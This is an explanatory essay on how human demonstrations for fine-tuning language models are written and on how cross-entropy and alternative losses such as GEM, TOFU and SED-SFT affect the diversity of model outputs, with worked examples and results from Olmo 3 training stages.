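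The long published excerpt comes from the evaluation instructions, so it shows only indirectly what the demonstration writers read. Evaluators should favour clear language, mark down "overly long or rambling answers", and not assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This is one particular idea of help, since a tutor might withhold the answer so that the student can find it, and a friend might say that the whole plan is a mistake.

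The OpenAssistant guidelines called for replies that were "polite, helpful, concise, friendly, and safety-aware". When a request involved danger, the assistant was supposed to point this out rather than refuse outright, but it was to decline requests for illegal or highly inappropriate material. By contrast, volunteers who wrote the user's side of a conversation were advised to write diverse and challenging requests. LIMA similarly combined varied prompts with uniform responses.

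Guidelines can exclude good answers as well as bad ones. One Portuguese prompt in the Aya dataset is a request for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. "Salvador" would be a good answer, but the response in the dataset also gives the city's founding date, mentions that it was Brazil's first capital, and describes its colonial architecture. Aya contributors were urged to expand short answers into sentences or paragraphs, which would have ruled out the one-word answer. OpenAssistant's preference for concise replies would more likely have ruled out the long one. A user checking a crossword would want the short answer and a user planning a holiday would want the long one, but the writer of a demonstration has to pick one without knowing which user is asking.

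Aya's records suggest that such guidance changes what people write. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a quality score based on other contributors' ratings, along with the advice about short answers. Responses then became markedly longer. There was no comparison group, so other changes during the project may have contributed. Edited responses were 25% longer on average than the originals, and reviewers were somewhat more likely to approve longer examples (a correlation of 0.27).

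Writers also pick up patterns that nobody stated as a rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied this in *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), which covers 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowd workers had written the test items after reading instructions with sample items. The samples often shared a pattern, which the workers repeated in much of what they wrote. Models trained on these datasets struggled with items that did not fit the pattern. The workers were not writing an assistant's replies, but people who write demonstrations also learn the job from samples. If every sample reply began by thanking the user, many writers would probably do the same.

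A guideline can also have a stronger effect than intended. OpenAI told contractors to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame, because contractors may have ranked hedged outputs higher and the reward model would have learned to do the same. If so, the guideline acted through rankings rather than demonstrations.

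The evidence is thinner for demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the OpenAssistant data followed the project's guidelines very consistently, but they give no measurement. They also say users found these models less robotic and more human than commercial ones. This is also anecdotal, though it would make sense if thousands of volunteers had written less uniformly than a small, closely supervised team.

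### One response per prompt

Guidelines leave room for several good answers to a prompt, but developers usually collect only one. OpenAI reported exactly as many demonstrations as prompts, so its data cannot show how a second contractor would have answered. The contractors knew nothing about the customer beyond the prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted. They could skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, which must have removed some cases where the best reply would have been a clarifying question.

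OpenAssistant let several volunteers reply to the same message, so each conversation grew into a tree of alternative replies. Other volunteers ranked the replies, and the project combined their rankings. The full dataset includes the lower-ranked replies, but a developer who wants the best data will naturally take the top-ranked branch. The project trained one of its own models only on top-ranked conversations.

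This kind of selection can turn a modest preference into a uniform style. Suppose every prompt has two good replies, a numbered list and a short personal answer, and six in ten raters prefer the list each time. If the developer keeps only the preferred reply, every demonstration will be a list, even though four in ten raters preferred the personal answer.

Volunteers also had an incentive to write what others would like. OpenAssistant awarded points for each task and displayed leaderboards. Writers earned extra points if other users ranked their replies highly, and could lose points if users voted their replies down. Aya also used a leaderboard, and later displayed each contributor's quality score on it. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor, so nobody else could review the work in those languages.

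Moderators removed some messages. In a sample of 74,781 OpenAssistant messages, moderators or the community had rejected 3,422 (4.6%). Software rated the rejected messages more toxic on average than the rest, but most were not very toxic. Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and poor grammar as other possible reasons for rejection. Replies to a deleted message also had to be deleted.

Much of this filtering is necessary, since an open website attracts spam, and filters for quality and style clearly improved LIMA. However, raters may give low scores to unfamiliar but correct answers as well as to wrong ones, and a filter based on those scores will remove both.

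### Whose idea of helpfulness?

Ouyang and colleagues openly discuss whose preferences InstructGPT reflects. The contractors were paid to write and rank responses under instructions from OpenAI's researchers, so the researchers' preferences also shaped the data. OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts, and so influenced which tasks the model learned to do well. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the customer base towards those employees' networks. People affected by the model who were neither customers nor contractors had no direct part in this process.

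The researchers do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They argue that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that more participation alone would not solve the problem.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues make a related criticism in their 2023 paper *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They compare AI researchers' use of "alignment" to what political theory calls an empty signifier, a term that people with different aims can all support because its content is not fixed. They ask researchers to specify which aspects of a model's behaviour matter, how to define them, and who decides on the definitions. The same questions apply to "helpful" in a guideline. At OpenAI, contractors who were unsure what the word required could ask the researchers in the chat room, so the researchers' answers became part of the definition.

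### Professionals for hire

A capable generalist could write InstructGPT's short demonstrations. As models improved, developers began paying for specialised knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help train models, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

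Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. Mercor put her on a project where hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal response to each question and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

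The industry calls the ideal response a "golden output" and the list of criteria a "rubric". A golden output can serve as an ordinary demonstration, while a rubric lets graders score a model's attempts. Software can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like.

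A rubric may allow more variety than a single golden output, because many different responses can meet the same criteria. How much variety it allows depends on what the criteria cover. A rubric for a legal memo might require only correct law and a clear recommendation, or it might also prescribe headings, length and tone. Dzieza found a recruitment notice for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain it in clear, logical language. Such a person would have to turn something that varies between groups of friends into general rules.

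Specialist firms also screen their applicants. The news site bianet reports that candidates on several platforms talk to an AI interviewer, which assesses their speech as well as their answers, including how often they say "um" and how logical their thinking appears from their pacing and pronunciation. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Outsiders cannot tell whether such interviews favour a particular way of speaking, but the fluency and logical order they reportedly assess are also familiar features of assistants' prose.

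Not all later projects have supervised their writers as closely as OpenAI supervised its early team. A communications expert told bianet that on her project the criteria kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and the workforce tripled. Most of Dzieza's interviewees also described growing demands, shorter deadlines and lower pay over time. Writers in these conditions have little reason to risk an unusual answer that a reviewer might reject.

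### What the laboratories keep private

Katya never learned whose model she was training. Managers referred only to "the client", projects had code names, and contracts barred workers who discovered a client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers, but this does not show which of their models used the firm's data, or for what.

No public account of a leading commercial model in 2026 appears to be as detailed as even the modest appendix on InstructGPT's contractors. Outsiders do not know how many people wrote demonstrations for these models, where the writers live, or what share of the responses came from other models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, describe how the companies want their models to behave, but neither describes the contractors or includes their task instructions or the answers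 that reviewers reject.

Even the laboratories may not know how some of their data was written. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her time limit for writing a request that would defeat a model fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her work and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder. She then had another chatbot check whether it sounded machine-written and rewrite it if so. The data companies strictly forbid this because they are selling human expertise, but their employees describe the effort to filter out AI-generated work as a constant battle.

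## What does training do when demonstrators disagree?

Two competent writers can answer the same request very differently, and guidelines and filters do not remove every such difference from the data. The cross-entropy loss trains a model to average the probabilities of the writers' answers rather than blend the answers into a compromise that neither would have written. A model that fitted its demonstrations perfectly would give each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the data.

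### A mixture of writers

Suppose that several demonstrators answer the same kind of request x. Demonstrator k writes a share wₖ of the demonstrations and gives response y with probability pₖ(y | x). A response drawn at random from the data then has the probability

m(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(y | x)

Write p(y | x) for the model's probabilities. Averaged over the data, the cross-entropy loss is

L(p) = −Σ m log p = −Σ m log m + Σ m log(m/p)

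where each sum runs over all possible responses. The first sum on the right measures how much the demonstrators vary, and training cannot change it. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1, which gives

Σ m log(p/m) ≤ Σ m (p/m − 1) = Σ p − Σ m ≤ 0

The divergence is zero only when p equals m everywhere. The loss is therefore lowest when

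p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(y | x)

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this result for experts with equal weights. They assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Under those conditions, the trained model reproduces the experts' disagreement in exact proportion.

A squared loss on a numerical property of the response, such as its length, would behave differently. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators write 200 words, 30% write 20 and 10% write 300. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.6 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 156 words, a length that nobody wrote. This happens because the model predicts a single number. If it predicted a probability for each length instead, a squared loss on those probabilities would also recover the mixture.

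### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and move to another city with a partner, and that of the demonstrators who answer such requests, 60% give direct advice, 30% ask a question first and 10% begin with the user's obligations to family. Suppose also that the first token determines which kind of answer follows, and that the model has fitted the mixture perfectly. Its answers then depend on the temperature. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

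| Kind of answer | Demonstrators | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct advice | 60% | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| question first | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| family first | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The model has learned all three kinds of answer in the right proportions, but with greedy decoding it appears to have learned only one.

The assumption about the first token matters because temperature acts on tokens, not on kinds of answer. If the direct advisers were split evenly among three opening words, each word would have a probability of 20%. If everyone who asks a question began with "What", that word would have 30%, and greedy decoding would always ask a question because "What" would be the most likely opening. At a temperature of 0.5, the split would be about 55% direct advice, 41% questions and 5% family first. A group's influence can therefore depend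 on how uniformly its demonstrators begin their answers.

Even a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly serves minorities badly. Suppose users want the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as demonstrators write them. At temperature 1, a user who wants family obligations considered first needs ten attempts on average to get such an answer. At 0.5 the average is 46, and greedy decoding never produces one. Users who want direct advice don't always get it either when the model samples. Across all users, the chance of getting the kind of answer they want is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% at temperature 1, 53% at 0.5 and 60% with greedy decoding. A developer who looked only at this overall figure would have good reason to choose greedy decoding, even though it never gives the minority the answer they want.

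The underlying problem is that the demonstrations show three ways people answer such requests, but not which users want which answer. Sometimes the request contains a clue, such as a mention of elderly parents, and a well-fitted model will use it. Otherwise, the model in effect chooses a standard at random.

If each demonstration were labelled with the demonstrator's group, g, the model would learn m(y | x, g) instead of m(y | x). Suppose that one group makes up a fifth of the demonstrators, and that 40% of its members put family first, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. The overall share is still 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%. With the right label, however, a user from this group would get a family-first answer 40% of the time at temperature 1, four times as often as without it. But 60% of the group's members would have answered differently, and a user who differs from most of their group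 would still face the same problem on a smaller scale.

### When sharpening is a gain

Sharpening a mixture can make a model better than the people it imitates, even though it looks like a pure loss in the advice example. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess. They trained small, 50-million-parameter models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The only information the models received about which moves were good was the result of each game.

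At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The effect disappears at temperature 1 because if the model reproduces the mixture of demonstrators, its average performance is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator.

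A low temperature turns the mixture into something like a majority vote, so no player has to be reliable as long as the players do not all make the same mistake. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 73%, and with greedy decoding it rises to 100%.

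The method can also combine specialists' knowledge. Suppose a lawyer and a cook each write half the demonstrations, and each knows every answer in their own field but guesses among ten possible answers in the other. On a legal question, the right answer has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and each wrong answer has 0.05. Greedy decoding therefore answers both legal and culinary questions correctly, which neither writer could do alone. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study simulated experts with different knowledge and describe three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They too find that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

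In the chess experiments, lowering the temperature improved play mainly in a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

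The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the moves in common positions, which varied less in this dataset than in the other two. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, which also differed in the players' strength.

Sampling at a low temperature makes rare continuations rarer, so it removes the family-first answer in the same way it removes a chess blunder. The result of the game shows that the blunder was worse, but personal advice has no such test, and a rare answer may reflect a different but reasonable standard. Low temperatures also make errors that most demonstrators share more frequent. If 60% of writers state the same false belief, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

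### Why real training keeps less than the mixture

The mixture result describes the end point of ideal training. A single training step shows how disagreement could persist, and why in practice it often doesn't. The model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities p. When a demonstration's next token is i, a training step on cross-entropy raises the score of i in proportion to 1 − pᵢ and lowers the score of every other token j in proportion to pⱼ.

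Suppose that the model has already reached 60/30/10 in the advice example. The steps then look like this, apart from a constant factor:

| Demonstration | Change to direct | Change to question | Change to family |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct advice (60% of cases) | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| question first (30%) | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| family first (10%) | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| weighted average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

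When demonstrators disagree, their opposing demonstrations keep the model from giving any one answer a probability near 1. But developers usually collect only one response per prompt, so the opposing demonstrations must come from other, similar prompts. A model that can tell these prompts apart may learn one answer for each instead of a distribution over all the answers. Training then keeps raising the probability of each prompt's demonstrated answer towards 1, because no opposing demonstration lowers it.

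Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, identify two weaknesses of cross-entropy for fine-tuning. It lowers the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated word, however reasonable, and it has no stopping point. If the demonstration is "I like coffee", training also makes "tea" less likely after "I like". Pretraining uses the same loss, but its enormous dataset also contains many sentences about tea, while a much smaller set of demonstrations may contain none.

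Repeated passes through the data, or epochs, give the model more chances to memorise individual answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, though the model began to overfit after the first, judging by its loss on held-out demonstrations. They continued because further epochs improved both reward-model scores and human ratings, and they chose the final demonstration-trained model by its reward-model score. LIMA's training showed the same pattern.

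Overconfidence is one possible cause. In the advice example, a model that reproduces the mixture has an average loss of 0.90 on new demonstrations, while one that assigns 98% probability to direct advice and 1% to each alternative has a loss of 1.85. Raters who see one response at a time may still prefer the overconfident model, since they cannot see which answers it has stopped giving. Neither InstructGPT nor LIMA measured variety at this point, so the connection remains an inference.

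A single pass over the training data is also enough to reduce variety. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on the Alpaca dataset, then had each model write ten responses to each of 100 story beginnings and 129 short requests. They scored the overlap in wording among the ten responses from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more variety. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short requests. Variety fell for all six models on both tasks, except for Qwen3 on stories. Qwen3 had already gone through post-training and kept trying to reason step by step.

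They attribute the decline to two processes, "ignorance" and "forgetting". Ignorance is a model's failure to learn rare patterns in the demonstrations, because the common ones dominate a short training run. Forgetting is the loss of possibilities the model learned in pretraining. In the advice example, ignorance would mean that the model learns too little from the family-first answers. Forgetting would remove a fourth kind of answer that the base model could have given but no demonstrator wrote, such as a story from someone who once made the same move.

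The comparison with the base model does not isolate either process. Another model wrote the Alpaca responses, one per instruction, so the demonstrations may have been less varied than web text. If they were, a model that fitted them perfectly would also become more uniform. Some of the base model's variety was of little use, since its stories scored 3.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.8 after training.

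### The chat template as a trigger

The chat template's markers around a request can also narrow the answers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five finished assistants the same requests in their usual chat template and as bare text, both at temperature 1. Across nine tasks, including explanations, stories and recommendations, the bare text produced more varied responses in 41 of 45 comparisons. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items, the template produced mostly science stories, while bare text also produced sport, health and politics.

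They then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Plain labels for the user and the assistant, with no special markers, still gave less variety than the bare request. In a test on 128 instructions, the template made the next token more predictable over the first 50 tokens. Raising the temperature increased variety with and without the template, but less with it. Asking the model to be creative increased variety on some tasks but made book recommendations less varied.

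A likely explanation is that the template surrounds every demonstration but not ordinary web text, so whatever the demonstrations have in common becomes linked to the template's markers. With the template, four of the five assistants were less varied than Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only instruction tuning, so later training may also contribute.

Yun and colleagues tested the template's role during training by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it. Variety below is the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt, where 0 means that all the responses are equivalent.

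| Measure | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of explanations | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Variety of short-story endings | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |

Removing the template from a model trained with it increases variety but also makes the model worse at following instructions. Some of the added variety is probably the base model's behaviour returning, including its failures to answer. The version that never had a template did at least as well on both accuracy tests and gave more varied explanations. Yun and colleagues say that its variety matches what bare prompts produce, but for story endings it was closer to the fully templated version. Removing the template in training therefore seems to help,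 but not to restore all of the variety.

### GEM

If cross-entropy takes probability from every alternative without limit, one remedy is to change the loss. Li and colleagues began with a rule that moves probability to the demonstrated token from whichever token is currently most likely, and stops once the demonstrated token is the most likely. Their final method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), is a smoother version of this rule.

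GEM uses a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution. For a setting β between 0 and 1, the copy gives token j the probability

sⱼ = pⱼ^(1/β) / Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/β)

which is the same as sampling at temperature β. With y as the demonstrated token, the loss is

L = −log p_y + Σⱼ sⱼ log pⱼ

and training treats s as fixed within each step. The first term raises the probability of the demonstrated token, as cross-entropy does. The second lowers tokens according to the sharpened copy, so it takes more from the leading alternatives and less from rare ones.

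In an example from Li and colleagues, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the demonstrated token. Cross-entropy changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. With β = 0.7, GEM changes them in proportion to about −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The least likely token's score falls a little over half as much under GEM as under cross-entropy.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy on the sharpened distribution. Write zⱼ for the score of token j, and let 1[i = j] equal 1 when i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Then log pᵢ changes with zⱼ at the rate 1[i = j] − pⱼ. Applying this to the two terms of GEM gives

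∂L/∂zⱼ = −(1[j = y] − pⱼ) + Σᵢ sᵢ (1[i = j] − pⱼ) = −1[j = y] + pⱼ + sⱼ − pⱼ = sⱼ − 1[j = y]

because the sᵢ sum to 1. Now take the temperature-scaled cross-entropy loss, −β log s_y. Since log s_y = z_y/β − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/β), its rate of change is

−β · (1/β) · (1[j = y] − sⱼ) = sⱼ − 1[j = y]

The two losses therefore produce identical training steps. Despite its game-theoretic derivation, GEM trains the sharpened distribution to match the demonstrations, which leaves the model's ordinary distribution flatter.

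With enough data, GEM would make s equal to the mixture m, and p proportional to m^β. For β = 0.7, the split in the advice example would become about 53/32/15 instead of 60/30/10. Sampling this model at a temperature of 0.7 would restore 60/30/10 exactly. In this ideal case, a developer could also get the 53/32/15 split from ordinary training by sampling at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge this but argue that fine-tuning stops well before the ideal solution, so GEM reaches different parameters from ordinary training with a changed temperature.

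Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for three epochs with each loss. GEM raised the average entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability, from 0.42 to 0.76. On a set of programming problems, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while the success rate for a single response hardly changed (32.7% against 32.6%). GEM also reduced the average drop from the base model's scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 1.5 points to 0.3. The smaller drop supports their view that preserving alternatives also preserves some of what the model learned in pretraining.

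### TOFU

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (tempered focal loss), combines GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. TOFU multiplies each GEM step by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is the model's probability for the demonstrated token. In formula form, the loss is −g(p_y, γ) · β log s_y, with g treated as fixed within each step. They use γ = 3 and β = 0.8. The weight is then about 0.004 when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9, and 1.29 when it gives 0.1. Demonstrations that the model already predicts well have almost no effect, while less expected ones have a large one. GEM is meant to reduce forgetting, and the weight g is meant to reduce ignorance.

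The table shows the results for the Mistral model. Another language model judged quality. λ-PR is an earlier loss also designed to promote diversity.

| Loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short requests | Quality, short requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
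| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU recovered most of the lost variety but reduced quality slightly. λ-PR produced by far the least overlap, but its responses were poor, so a low overlap score alone is weak evidence that a method works well.

Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled every model at temperature 1 in these tests. GEM and TOFU deliberately leave the distribution flatter at that setting, so raising the cross-entropy model's temperature might give part of the same advantage. A fairer comparison would raise that temperature and match the models on quality. Their mathematics results are stronger evidence, because they sampled TOFU at 0.3 and cross-entropy at 1. With 16 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model found at least one correct answer to 88.0% of school problems when trained with TOFU,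 compared with 81.7% when trained with cross-entropy. However, a smaller share of the TOFU model's attempts were correct (46.8% against 60.1%).

A flatter distribution makes all rare responses more likely, including unwelcome ones. Qwen3 and Phi-4 normally refuse many harmful requests. On one test of such requests, their failure rates were 54.4% and 49.3% after training with cross-entropy, 56.8% and 52.4% with TOFU, and 61.9% and 56.7% with GEM. A second test showed smaller and less consistent differences. Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU adds no new vulnerability. That is reasonable given the small gap between TOFU and cross-entropy, but GEM's gap of about 7.5 percentage points on the first test is less reassuring.

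### SED-SFT

GEM and TOFU apply the same rule at every token, but many tokens leave no room for legitimate disagreement. After "5 × 3 =", a varied set of answers is just a set of mistakes. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore encourage variety only where the model already sees several possibilities. Their loss at each position is

L = −log p_y + λ · M · (p_y − 1/2)²

where λ is 1 in all their experiments. M is 1 if the model's top few tokens together have less than a certain probability, and 0 otherwise. In the best setting, the threshold selected the 30% of positions where the top two tokens had the lowest combined probability. At these positions the extra term penalises probabilities far from one half.

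When a model sees the same single demonstration repeatedly, the penalty slows its move towards certainty but does not stop it. The slope of the combined loss is (2p_y + 1)(p_y − 1)/p_y, which is negative for every probability below 1. Only Li and colleagues' original rule has a stopping point; GEM has none when β is above 0.

When demonstrators really disagree, the losses would settle at different shares. The following figures come from setting the average training step to zero in the advice example, with β = 0.7 for GEM, β = 0.8 and γ = 3 for TOFU, and M = 1 for SED-SFT.

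| Loss | Direct | Question | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| SED-SFT | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| GEM | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| TOFU | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Only cross-entropy would reproduce the demonstrators' shares. The other losses favour minority answers, and TOFU would double the share of the smallest group. That may be useful if training would otherwise lose these answers, but the sizes of the distortion and the correction are both unknown. None of the three papers reports training a model on demonstrators with known disagreements and then counting the shares. They measure variety in wording or success over repeated attempts.

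Chen, Liu and Meng wanted more variety mainly to help the reinforcement learning that follows, because a model can't discover a good solution it never tries. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, on 20,000 mathematics examples. On difficult competition problems, SED-SFT reduced the overlap between the Llama model's solutions from 43.12 to 35.57. Before reinforcement learning, both SED-SFT models were slightly less accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. Afterwards they were more accurate, by an average of 2.06 points for Llama and 1.20 for Qwen across eight tests.

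GEM ended with lower scores than cross-entropy for both models, although it had also produced more varied solutions in the Llama test, so variety alone did not guarantee a better result. SED-SFT's results depended on its settings. Of the six combinations of threshold and number of top tokens that the researchers tried with Llama, two did worse than cross-entropy and two did better by less than a tenth of a point.

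## How much variety is lost at the demonstration stage, and how much later?

In two families of openly documented models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, output diversity falls most during instruction tuning. Several other studies found the main loss during preference tuning. Both findings can be correct, because developers use different demonstrations and a later stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. The size of the loss also depends on how researchers measure variety and whether they count wrong answers that disappear.

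### How researchers measure variety

Researchers usually give a model the same prompt several times and compare the responses. Suppose someone asks a model four times whether to take up the piano at sixty. The model recommends it twice in almost the same words and once in quite different words, and then advises against it. A count of word sequences, a comparison of meanings and a test for contradiction would each give a different measure of how varied these responses are.

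The simplest method is to count distinct word sequences. Longer texts repeat more, so a common version, EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams), corrects for length. If the responses contain T sequences in total, of which U are different, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from V possibilities. Researchers average the score over sequences of one to five tokens.

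To compare meanings, they use an embedding model, which converts each response into a vector, e. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For K responses, embedding diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

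The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different responses. Researchers arrange the cosines in a K-by-K matrix, divide every entry by K, and calculate the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Four responses that form two pairs, identical within each pair and unrelated across pairs, have a Vendi score of 2 and an embedding diversity of 0.67.

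However, a Vendi score of 2 does not always mean two distinct answers. If 16 responses all differ slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.875 between every pair, the Vendi score is about 2.0, although no response offers a real alternative. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the score is only about 1.3, although there are two distinct answers. Embedding diversity is 0.125 in both cases.

Another method uses a classifier to detect contradictions. For each pair of responses, the classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is one minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is close to 0 when the responses imply each other, close to 1 when they are logically independent, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. In the piano example, the advice against lessons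 would raise this score but might hardly affect embedding diversity, because all four responses are about the same subject.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well several measures of variety agree with human judgement. Crowd workers wrote five different continuations to make a varied set, and paraphrased one of them five times to make a uniform set. On one test of 200 sets, embeddings separated the two kinds with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for counting distinct word sequences. Counting distinct word sequences is therefore a weak guide to variety of content, though embeddings also make a fair number of mistakes.

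### Three routes through Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, is the most detailed comparison of training stages. It tests 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all derived from one base model through three training routes.

The Think line learns to reason at length before it answers. Its demonstrations came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its demonstrations came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went through only reinforcement learning.

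Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, open-ended requests, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and every model wrote 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results describe only the final answers.

The table shows the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

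| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two supervised lines ended with similarly low diversity but lost it at different points in training. Average embedding diversity fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

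The Instruct figure of −38 is relative to the base model, but Instruct training started from the instruction-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct demonstrations therefore raised average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Further instruction tuning can evidently restore some variety when the new demonstrations are more varied than the old ones. Starting from a narrowed model may also have affected the result, and nobody trained an Instruct model directly from the base model for comparison.

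DPO removed 23 points from the Instruct line and only 4 from the Think line. The Instruct model had more diversity to lose, but that does not explain the whole difference, because DPO removed about 37% of its remaining diversity and only about 11% of the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after narrow instruction tuning, the model barely distinguishes the better response from the worse one in each preference pair, so DPO has little difference to amplify. The two lines also used different preference data. The Instruct set included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

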